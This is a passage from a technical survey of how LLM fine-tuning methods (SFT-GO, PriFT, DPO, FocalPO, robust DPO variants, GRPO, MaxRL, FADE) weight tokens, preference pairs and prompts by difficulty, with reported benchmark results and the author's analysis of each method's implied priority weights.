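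Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, apply group DRO inside each response. They divide its tokens into an important and an unimportant group, and minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{all}}+\lambda\max(\ell_{\text{important}},\ell_{\text{unimportant}}),$$

where each $\ell$ is an average cross-entropy and $\lambda$ starts at or stays at 0.9. If the important tokens make up a tenth of the text and have the higher loss, each of them gets 91 times the weight of any other token. One version of the method picks the important tokens with a model built to compress prompts. Another uses a word-frequency score that favours words common in one text and rare elsewhere.

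They fine-tuned two Llama models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, and on the much larger Alpaca set, with five random seeds each. The table gives averages over their benchmarks.

| Model and dataset | Cross-entropy | Groups from compression model | Groups from word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, LIMA | 40.55 | 41.95 | 41.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 45.12 | 47.33 | 46.95 |
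| Llama-3.2-3B, Alpaca | 43.96 | 44.89 | 44.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 50.02 | 51.21 | 51.14 |

These gains are larger than those of instance-reweighted DRO, but it isn't clear that prioritising harder tokens caused them. When tokens were grouped by word frequency, the loss on important tokens soon fell below the loss on unimportant ones, so the worst-group term switched to the unimportant ones. Kim and colleagues observe that training then resembled ordinary training, yet the benchmark gains were almost as large. By design, the method also can't favour one prompt over another, because both groups of tokens come from the same response.

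### Evidence for favouring probable tokens

*Beyond Log Likelihood* compares cross-entropy with the plain average of token probabilities in three areas. Before training, the models gave the target tokens average probabilities of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in puzzles that involve reading words drawn in large letters made of text characters.

| Task | Model | Before training | Cross-entropy | Plain average |
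|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, ten benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Drawn-letter puzzles, exact answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, the plain average gave the best results on all four models tested. Cross-entropy did about as well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average score of 38.2, once training skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. In tests on a smaller model, the least probable tenth of tokens accounted for most of the damage. This is probably because the tokens to which a strong model assigns low probability are often noise or merely differ in style, so training on them adds little and disrupts what the model has already learned.

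The plain average failed completely on the puzzles and left the model worse than before. The similarity between its answers and the right ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2 on a 100-point scale. When a token's probability is 0.01, cross-entropy pushes its underlying score 100 times as hard as the plain average does.

The same reversal appeared in languages with little training data, where cross-entropy beat the plain average on both models tested. A developer trying to help speakers of a badly served language could therefore harm them by using the loss that works best for mathematics. *Beyond Log Likelihood* recommends checking the model's average probability on examples of the task before choosing a loss. That average is useful for choosing token weights, even though it is a poor guide to the success rate.

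The plain average gives the same gradient as cross-entropy with each token's loss multiplied by its current probability. Tokens that start out probable therefore get more training and become more probable still, while the others fall behind. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this feedback by taking the multiplier from a frozen copy of the model. A small gain in a token's probability then has weight $p_0/p$, where $p_0$ is the token's probability under the frozen copy and $p$ is its current probability. Every token starts with a weight of 1, as under the plain average. A token that rises from 0.05 to 0.50 then has a weight of 0.1, while one that falls from 0.05 to 0.01 has a weight of 5. PriFT therefore favours probable tokens relative to cross-entropy, but gives extra weight to tokens whose probability falls during training.

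A second version of PriFT keeps or drops each target token according to its rank. It keeps the target if at least half of the frozen model's probability lies on tokens that are no more likely than the target. For example, it keeps a target with probability 0.3 if that is the model's first choice, but drops it if another token has probability 0.6.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and sampled 16 responses to each test problem. They report average accuracy and pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct response among the 16.

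| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| Multiplier from model in training | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| Multiplier from frozen model | 39.65 | 68.62 |
| Rank rule from frozen model | 40.67 | 69.60 |

With the multiplier from the model in training, average accuracy rose by 15 points, but the number of problems the model could solve at least once fell. That drop is worrying for anyone concerned with the worst-handled prompts. The frozen multiplier improved both measures. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, even the rank rule lowered pass@16 slightly, from 66.40 to 65.58, while raising average accuracy from 29.87 to 39.21.

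PriFT also provides evidence for training on improbable tokens. In a medical test on LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues used the frozen model to split the target tokens by probability. Accuracy was 35.68% after training on the less probable half, 30.59% after training on the more probable half, and 33.37% after training on all tokens. The frozen multiplier gave 35.81%, about the same as the less probable half. So no simple rule about probable and improbable tokens holds even within one task.

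These experiments change the weights of tokens, so they don't settle how to weight prompts. A developer could give extra weight to problems with low success rates while skipping the least plausible tokens in their solutions. None of these studies tests that combination, but it seems more promising than a steeper token loss in areas where the model is already strong.

### Which pairs DPO pushes hardest

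DPO has a built-in weight of the same form as cross-entropy. Let $m$ be the margin, the whole expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

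DPO weights the gradient from each preference pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. The weight is 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2 and 0.12 for one with a margin of 2, so the first pair's gradient is weighted about seven times as heavily.

This weighting gives less priority to prompts the model handles badly than it appears to. The model in training starts as an exact copy of the frozen one, so every margin is initially zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however badly the model handles the prompt. Only as training proceeds do the pairs that have improved least since the start get more weight than the others.

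The weight can also shrink before the model corrects a wrong ranking. Suppose the frozen model gives the rejected response $e^{20}$ times the probability of the chosen one, and $\beta=0.1$. The ranking flips only when the margin passes 2, and by then the weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.12. This may help explain an earlier finding, cited in *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), that DPO rarely corrects pairs ranked wrongly at the start of training.

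Liu and colleagues respond by giving less weight to the worst of these pairs. Let $q=\sigma(m)$. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by $q^\gamma$, with $\gamma=0.05$, whereas the focal loss would use $(1-q)^\gamma$. The weight on the pair becomes $(1-q)\,q^\gamma(1+\gamma\log q)$.

| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| FocalPO, $\gamma=0.05$ | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
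| Focal loss, $\gamma=1$ | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

FocalPO mainly reduces the weight on badly misranked pairs, some of which may have the wrong label. Liu and colleagues describe it as emphasizing pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but in their formula the weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where the pair is still misranked. A pair at −2 gets six times the weight of one at 2.

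On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, Llama-3-Instruct (8B) had a length-corrected win rate of 54.7% after FocalPO and 48.2% after DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, its win rates were 34.6% after FocalPO and 33.1% after DPO. For Mistral-Base (7B), FocalPO led DPO by 22.5% to 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 17.1% to 16.4% on Arena-Hard. FocalPO's advantage was smaller on the harder prompts for both models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 72.6 after FocalPO and 75.4 after DPO.

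Liu and colleagues also tried the focal loss in its usual direction, and it did worse than DPO. But they used $\gamma=1$ for this test and $\gamma=0.05$ for FocalPO, so they compared a strong emphasis on hard pairs with a very mild emphasis on easier ones. The result doesn't rule out a gain from a mild emphasis on hard pairs.

### Robust preference training

Distributionally robust versions of preference training let an adversary change the data within a set distance, and the way that distance is measured determines which changes the method protects against. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, which is the share of the total weight that the adversary moves. In a batch of ten equally weighted pairs with a limit of $\rho=0.2$, the adversary takes all the weight from the two pairs with the lowest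 loss and adds it to the pair with the highest, which then has 30% of the weight. At $\rho=1$, the pair with the highest loss has all the weight, so each step trains on a single pair.

This study trained on one collection of preference data and tested on others, so it is the closest of the studies of robust training to a test on new kinds of prompts. For reward models built on Gemma-2B, the average score on RewardBench was 72.3 with ordinary training, 72.9 at $\rho=0.2$, 61.0 at $\rho=0.4$ and 46.4 at $\rho=1$. The gain at $\rho=0.2$ is within the margin of error. At that setting, the score on reasoning rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but the score on difficult conversations fell from 45.0 to 42.5.

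DPO tolerated larger values of $\rho$ better. Accuracy on the unfamiliar MT-Bench data rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at $\rho=0.4$, then fell to 62.5% at $\rho=1$. On HHH-Alignment, also unfamiliar, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at $\rho=0.8$ but fell to 64.5% at $\rho=1$. Accuracy on held-out data from the training collection also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at $\rho=1$. Protection against shifted prompts can't explain that last gain, so the reweighting may have made DPO learn faster. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against the reward model, Mandal and colleagues found smaller and less regular changes.

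Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, offer two other versions. KLDPO gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its DPO loss and $\tau$ sets how even the weights are. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which lets the adversary alter the examples themselves and charges by how far each one moves. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly:

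$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_{z_i}\ell_i\|^2},$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th example. The penalty encourages stable behaviour around each prompt, and a prompt that the model handles badly gets no extra weight unless the loss there is also sensitive to small changes.

Their main tests change the preferences but not the kinds of prompts. In one, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in the text, then tested it as the reward shifted towards anger. DPO got much worse, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable.

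Xu and colleagues also report large gains over DPO on general benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO raised the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24 and instruction following from 0.62 to 0.72, while multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.34. But the DPO baseline looks unusually weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same model with ordinary DPO, using different data but the same reward model as judge. Their model scored 19.5% in mathematics and 75.4% in instruction following, close to KLDPO's results. Much of KLDPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from a problem with the DPO run.

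TPO gives the adversary three separate powers. It can change the proportions of the groups, perturb the numerical representation of each prompt, and flip a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels. The third power turns the loss on a pair into

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max(m,0).$$

For $\rho$ below one half, this loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.94 at $\rho=0.05$. DPO keeps pushing every margin upwards, but TPO stops there. TPO weights pairs with positive margins by $\sigma(-m)-\rho$ and misranked pairs as DPO does. It therefore gives misranked pairs more relative weight by reducing the weight on the others, which is the opposite of FocalPO's adjustment.

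Jian and Yang tested the method with Qwen2.5-0.5B on emotional texts divided into six clusters. They shifted the prompts by replacing words with synonyms, and the groups by changing the clusters' proportions. The table shows the percentage of pairs the trained model ranked correctly.

| Method | Synonyms, average | Synonyms, worst group | New proportions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.17 | 76.98 | 76.15 |
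| Group weights only | 83.46 | 78.28 | 76.76 |
| Perturbed prompts only | 84.69 | 81.05 | 80.43 |
| WDPO | 85.08 | 82.20 | 78.90 |
| TPO, all three | 85.47 | 82.56 | 81.65 |

Perturbing the prompts helped the worst group far more than weighting the groups did, even when the groups' proportions shifted. Making the model less sensitive to wording seems to have improved it on every cluster, whereas group weights could only move training effort between clusters. The synonym test is weak evidence about a change in what people ask, because it changes the wording of each request but not its subject.

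WDPO's advantage didn't carry over to Llama-3.2-1B. There its worst-group accuracy under new proportions was 80.86%, below the 83.44% of ordinary DPO.

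## Weighting prompts in reinforcement learning with checked answers

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model answers each prompt itself, so training doesn't depend on a single reference text and the success rate $p$ enters the objective directly. Each algorithm therefore has a definite priority weight, even if its designers didn't choose one. Davis and Recht point out that designers usually justify their formulas as ways to reduce noise, but many formulas also change what training maximises.

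### What common algorithms maximise

The model samples $M$ responses to a prompt, and the algorithm multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a number called the response's advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1, the rule for setting the advantage determines the transform $h$.

REINFORCE gives correct responses an advantage of 1 and wrong ones 0, which maximises the average success rate across prompts. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over only the correct responses, and skips the prompt if there are none. With eight responses per prompt, a single correct response has eight times the influence it has under REINFORCE, while a prompt with all eight correct has the same influence under both methods. Davis and Recht show that the resulting transform of the success rate is close to the logarithm, and gets closer as the number of responses per prompt, $M$, grows. To maximise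 the logarithm exactly, an algorithm can keep sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses. At a success rate of 0.05, this takes 20 responses per success on average, and it never finishes on a prompt the model can't solve.

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the $M$ responses from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own responses. The division does change it. With rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO has the transform and weight

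$$h(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p,\qquad h'(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This idealised result assumes that the algorithm uses the exact value of $p$. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, optimises the plain average. Dividing by the variance instead gives a transform close to the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Training can also target pass@k, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$ and has the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$.

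| Objective | Weight at 0.05 | Weight at 0.50 | Weight at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 responses | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| GRPO, idealised | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

GRPO's weight falls as $p$ rises to one half, then increases, so above one half GRPO is the opposite of prioritarian. If an update lowers $p$ from 0.50 to 0.49 on one prompt and raises it from 0.95 to 0.96 on another, the average stays the same but GRPO's objective improves, even though a prioritarian would see this as a transfer from the worse off to the better off.

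With only eight responses per prompt, GRPO gives harder prompts little extra weight, even among prompts with success rates below one half. A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 gets about 1.3 times the weight of one at 0.50, compared with 2.3 times in the idealised version. Most of the difference arises because a prompt contributes nothing when all eight responses fail.

Pass@8 is prioritarian, and its weights fall very steeply as the success rate rises. A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 gets about 89 times the weight of one at 0.50, compared with 10 times under the logarithm. This suits a user who can check eight answers, because at a success rate of 0.50 she already gets at least one right answer 99.6% of the time. For a user who reads only one answer, pass@8 gives too little weight to prompts that still fail half the time.

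A developer can implement other curves by changing how the advantages are computed. For each response, Davis and Recht's method counts how many of the other $M-1$ responses to the same prompt are correct. If the count is $s$, the response's advantage should be $h'\!\left(\frac{s}{M-1}\right)$ higher if it is correct than if it is wrong. For the exponential curve with $\kappa=2.75$, using eight responses gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 about 11.8 times the weight of one at 0.95, almost exactly the intended 11.9. The method works less well for Atkinson's curves, because their slope is infinite at zero.

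### Why GRPO also appears to favour middling prompts

Many papers describe GRPO as concentrating on prompts of intermediate difficulty, which seems to contradict the table. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula that reconciles the two descriptions. Let $G_1$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses and $G_0$ the average over wrong ones. The gradient of the success rate is $\nabla p=p\,G_1$. Because the gradients average to zero over all responses, $p\,G_1+(1-p)\,G_0=0$. Combining the two equations gives

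$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(G_1-G_0).$$

The contrast $G_1-G_0$ is the direction that makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. An algorithm with priority weight $h'(p)$ multiplies this contrast by $h'(p)\,p(1-p)$. For GRPO, this factor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p=1/2$.

| Objective | Multiplier on the contrast at 0.05 | At 0.50 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
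| GRPO, idealised | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Logarithm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pass@8 | 0.27 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

The priority weight measures how much a small gain in a prompt's success rate adds to the objective, and the multiplier on the contrast measures how strongly training pushes for that gain. If the contrasts are about the same size on every prompt, GRPO pushes hardest on prompts with middling success rates, even though gains there add the least to its objective. The multipliers for the plain average and the logarithm match those in the earlier toy case, where a single score set the success rate.

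A developer who weights prompts for moral reasons should choose the curve by its priority weight, which reflects the value judgement, while one who wants faster learning should look at the multiplier.

### MaxRL and its expansion in pass@k

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* develops rejection sampling into a method called MaxRL. For each prompt, MaxRL samples $N$ responses and computes the share that are correct, $\hat p$. It then sets each response's advantage to

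$$\frac{r-\hat p}{\hat p},$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, and skips the prompt if no response is correct. The only difference from GRPO is that MaxRL divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation.

If two of eight responses are correct, $\hat p$ is 0.25, and MaxRL gives each correct response an advantage of 3 and each wrong one −1. GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, the advantages are 0.33 and −1 under MaxRL, and 0.58 and −1.73 under GRPO. MaxRL therefore makes a larger update than GRPO on the harder prompt and a smaller one on the easier prompt.

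The method's justification comes from a standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The probability that $k$ responses all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which is 1 minus pass@k. Differentiating term by term gives

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Training on the logarithm thus amounts to training on pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with shrinking weights. The plain average keeps only the $k=1$ term. Averaging over the correct responses among $N$ samples keeps the first $N$ terms exactly, and the priority weight becomes

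$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

Because MaxRL subtracts the mean and skips prompts with no success, it in fact keeps $N-1$ terms, which changes little when $N$ is large.

With REINFORCE, extra responses only make the update less noisy, but with MaxRL they also make the objective steeper. The number of terms kept is an upper limit on the weight. With the first 16 terms, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gets a weight of about 15, whereas the logarithm would give it 100. Like the exponential family's bounded weights, this limit is useful because estimates near zero are the least reliable. However, a developer who uses fewer responses to save computation also gives hard prompts less priority.

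### Results for MaxRL

The experiments compare MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The comparison with RLOO tests the effect of extra weight on hard prompts more cleanly, because RLOO maximises the average success rate, with every prompt weighted equally. GRPO also differs from MaxRL by giving extra weight to easy prompts.

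The clearest result came from a very small model trained to find paths through a million computer-generated mazes. MaxRL with only 4 responses per prompt did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. A second experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and reached a higher peak, so a developer who stopped the run early would have concluded that the weighting hurt.

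The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, and its advantage was greatest when the models had many attempts at each problem. GRPO's pass@k fell below that of the untrained model at large $k$, while MaxRL's was higher than both in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to do equally well, but this saving isn't available to a user who can't check the answers.

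Benchmark averages don't show whether the worst-handled prompts improved, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also tracks the share of training prompts with at least one correct response. MaxRL kept this share higher than GRPO did, and the gap persisted during training. GRPO and RLOO pushed success rates towards 0 and 1, while MaxRL left more prompts with intermediate rates. This is direct evidence that the extra weight kept some hard prompts from going unsolved, at least in small models working on mathematics and mazes.

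### Training from scratch and after supervised fine-tuning

Heckel and colleagues tested several prompt weights under two kinds of starting conditions. In the first, the model begins with almost no ability at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which started at a success rate of about 0.025, on arithmetic puzzles, including some that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. They used 16 responses per prompt.

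| Rule | Weight at 0.05 | Weight at 0.50 | Weight at 0.95 | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.74 |
| GRPO | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | about 0.74 |
| Uniform-R, $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 | about 0.74 |
| Linear-R, $\frac1p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | about 0.80 |
| Sqrt-R, $\frac{1}{p\sqrt{1-p}}$ | 20.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | about 0.80 |
| Plateau-R | 10.5 | 2 | 4.6 | about 0.80 |

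Plateau-R gives prompts half the weight that Uniform-R does when their success rate is below one half, and the same weight as GRPO when it is above. The three rules that ended at 0.80 all give a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 more weight than one with a success rate of 0.95. Uniform-R gives hard prompts as much weight as Linear-R does, but it gives easy prompts the same weight as hard ones, and it did no better than the plain average. The weight of hard prompts relative to easy ones seems to be what matters.

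All the rules performed about equally for the first 150 to 200 steps. The symmetric ones then levelled off while the asymmetric ones kept improving, when many prompts still had low success rates. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results, so the 6-point gap is probably not due to chance. In a second test from scratch, with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the advantage over GRPO was slight.

In the other starting condition, supervised fine-tuning has already made the model competent, and the choice of rule made no meaningful difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began at 0.38 on the MATH benchmark and finished between 0.53 and 0.56 under every rule. A small DeepSeek reasoning model went from about 0.40 to 0.55, and again no rule was clearly better than the others. Late in the MATH run, almost no prompts had success rates that were low but above zero, so steeper weights had few prompts to act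 on. A developer can check for this before training by plotting the prompts' success rates.

Heckel and colleagues also ask which weight raises a single prompt's success rate fastest. In their simplified model, $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)\,h'(p)$, and the total weight between the starting and target success rates is fixed. The fastest choice is then $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's weight. If time at success rate $p$ is multiplied by $1/p$, because successes are rarer at low $p$, the fastest choice is Sqrt-R's weight. That weight rises again above a success rate of two thirds, so even the rule designed for hard prompts isn't prioritarian throughout. The result depends on which quantity is held fixed, and the model leaves out the effect of training on one prompt on the others. It gives a reason to expect steeper weights to help when successes are rare, but doesn't establish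 a best curve for a whole training set.

### When every sampled response fails

A prompt whose sampled responses all fail produces no update under REINFORCE or rejection sampling, however large its weight, because there is no correct response to reinforce. It produces no update under GRPO either, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, sampling 16 responses instead of 8 reduces the chance that they all fail from 66% to 44%. A prompt whose responses are all correct also produces no update under GRPO, but this matters less when the aim is to improve on the prompts the model handles worst.

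Some methods do update on these prompts. Linear-R uses the same advantage formula as MaxRL but keeps the prompts that MaxRL skips. The formula always gives wrong responses an advantage of −1, so if all the responses are wrong, training makes them all less likely.

The evidence is mixed on whether ignoring prompts with no success helps. In the arithmetic test, Heckel and colleagues found that Plateau-R did worse and trained less stably when it ignored these prompts, though it still beat GRPO. On GSM8K, however, they had to ignore them for the first 50 to 100 steps, because nearly every prompt was failing and the updates from failing prompts outweighed the rest. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results from ignoring them throughout training.

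The average effect of these updates is small. For Linear-R, they add $(1-p)^{M-1}$ to a prompt's priority weight. With 16 responses and a success rate of 0.05, that is 0.46 out of a total of 11.2. If the true success rate is zero, the updates average to zero and only add noise. The benefit in the arithmetic test therefore probably came from something other than extra priority, such as pushing the model to try different kinds of answer. Making wrong answers less likely gives the model no information about which answer is right, and some of these prompts may have no answer that the model could find.

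Wrong responses are useful when a prompt also has some correct ones. Heckel and colleagues tested rejection sampling, which aims at nearly the same transform as Linear-R but learns only from correct responses. It performed significantly worse than Linear-R and worse than all the other rules, including GRPO. Two algorithms with almost the same average objective can still give very different results because one has noisier updates.

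### How far to focus on hard prompts

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, varied the steepness while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. Their family of rules multiplies the contrast between right and wrong responses by

$$p(1-p)^\alpha,$$

up to a constant. This corresponds to a priority weight of $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha=1$ the rule is Dr. GRPO, which they refer to simply as GRPO, and at $\alpha=8$ it has the same relative weights as pass@8. The multiplier peaks at a success rate of $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is one half at $\alpha=1$, one third at $\alpha=2$ and one quarter at $\alpha=3$.

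They trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems and tested them on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of newer problems. The best results came from rules whose multiplier peaked at success rates between 0.3 and 0.5. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Rule | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Dr. GRPO ($\alpha=1$) | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| 7B | $\alpha=2$ | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
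| 7B | Pass@8 | 33.8 | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| 7B | FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |
| 32B | Dr. GRPO ($\alpha=1$) | 62.0 | 76.7 | 83.7 |
| 32B | $\alpha=2$ | 61.2 | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| 32B | FADE | 63.1 | 77.9 | 85.3 |

Focusing more strongly on the hardest prompts helped only the 7B model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition not used in this training, $\alpha=2$ raised the 7B model's pass@1 from 37.9% to 41.8% but lowered the 32B model's from 58.4% to 41.2%. That 17-point loss on another kind of task is a serious drawback for weights that did not improve programming.

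The difference may come from the training data rather than model size. Decugis and colleagues removed easy problems from the 32B model's training set, so that it started with an average success rate of about 0.5. The 7B model trained on the full set and started at about 0.3. Removing the easy problems had already given them zero weight in the 32B run, which left less for $\alpha=2$ to correct.

Their explanation compares the signal in each prompt's update with the update's variance. With $G$ responses, the variance of the estimated gradient is roughly proportional to $1/(G\,p(1-p))$, because rare outcomes supply few examples. If every prompt carries equally useful information, the best multiplier is inversely proportional to this variance, which gives $p(1-p)$, or $\alpha=1$. Focusing more on hard prompts helps only if they carry more information. To justify $\alpha=3$ over $\alpha=1$, a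 prompt with $p=0.25$ would have to carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as one with $p=0.50$, and a prompt with $p=0.10$ would have to carry 3.2 times as much.

Focusing more strongly on hard prompts also leaves fewer prompts with a substantial weight, and it makes the weights noisier because the algorithm estimates them from a few responses. As the model improves, fewer useful hard prompts remain, so a steep rule that helps early can waste most of each batch later. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the signal from which rule worked best instead of measuring it directly, so a developer can't use the analysis to choose $\alpha$ in advance.

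FADE, their proposed method, starts with a hard focus and relaxes it as the model improves. It sets

$$\alpha=\frac{3(1-\bar p)}{2\bar p},$$

limited to between 1 and 3, where $\bar p$ is a running average of the success rate during training. At an average of 0.3 this gives the maximum of 3, at 0.5 it gives 1.5, and from 0.6 upwards it gives 1. A second control increases the weight on wrong responses when the model's output becomes too uniform. FADE reached its best pass@1 20,000 steps earlier than $\alpha=2$ on the 7B model.

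FADE's weights suit a developer who wants faster learning, because they disappear once the model does well on average. They suit a prioritarian less well, because the relative weight of two prompts depends on $\bar p$. Progress on other prompts can therefore remove the priority of one that the model still fails.

Comparisons of weighting rules must also account for update size. Decugis and colleagues found that, on the 7B model, pass@8 produced gradients only 4% as large as Dr. GRPO's, while MaxRL's were 2.8 times as large. At the same learning rate, a steep rule can therefore look worse just because its updates are small. Developers should tune the learning rate separately for each rule before comparing them.

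### Drawing hard prompts more often

A training program can instead apply the weight by drawing harder prompts more often. Heckel and colleagues describe how the developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew problems in proportion to $1-\hat p$, the estimated failure rate. If there were only three prompts, with estimated success rates of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, the program would draw them about 63%, 33% and 3% of the time.

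The full priority weight is this frequency times the algorithm's own weight. Combined with Dr. GRPO, it is $1-p$, the same as the rule with $\alpha=2$. Combined with GRPO, it is

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

or 4.4, 1 and 0.23 at the three success rates. This falls all the way from 0 to 1, so the sampling removes GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts. Decugis and colleagues list a different weight for Kimi's scheme, one that would favour middling prompts, but it doesn't follow from multiplying the frequency by GRPO's weight.

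Sampling by failure rate most often draws the prompts that the model never solves, which usually produce no update. In the arithmetic test, Heckel and colleagues applied the combined GRPO weight directly, without changing the sampling, but it did worse than the other asymmetric rules. Their version also ignored prompts with no correct response, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the curve from that of leaving those prompts out.

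A retry rule can produce the same weighting without a table of estimated success rates. Decugis and colleagues show that if training sends a prompt back for another round with probability $1-p$, the extra round contributes the same as $\alpha=2$. The program could sample one response to each prompt and revisit the prompts the model gets wrong. This uses more computation than reweighting, but it gives the model more chances to find a correct response.

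### Where adversarial weighting sent the extra effort

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses an adversary to choose which prompts get more weight. Its first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass@8 and sorts the prompts into ten bins, from bin 0 (below 0.1) to bin 9 (0.9 and above). It then multiplies the advantages in each bin by the exponential of the bin's recent average loss, up to a cap. Unlike group DRO, it uses a moving average instead of a running total, so a bin with a steady loss keeps a steady weight.

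Bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 0.6 and 0.9, ended up with the most weight. That range corresponds to a success rate of about 0.11 to 0.25 on a single response. These prompts are hard, but the model did worst on those in bin 0, where the success rate is below about 0.013. Early in training, the weights favoured bins easier than the average prompt's. The gap then shrank, and for the largest model it eventually reversed slightly.

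Prompt-GDRO's loss helps explain this. GRPO's advantages add up to zero for each prompt, so before an update moves the model, the reward part of the loss averages zero at every success rate. That leaves only a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A high-loss bin therefore doesn't necessarily contain many failures, and an adversary that seeks out high losses may not find the prompts the model handles worst. A developer who wants the weights to follow failure can use the failure rate, $1-p$, as the loss.

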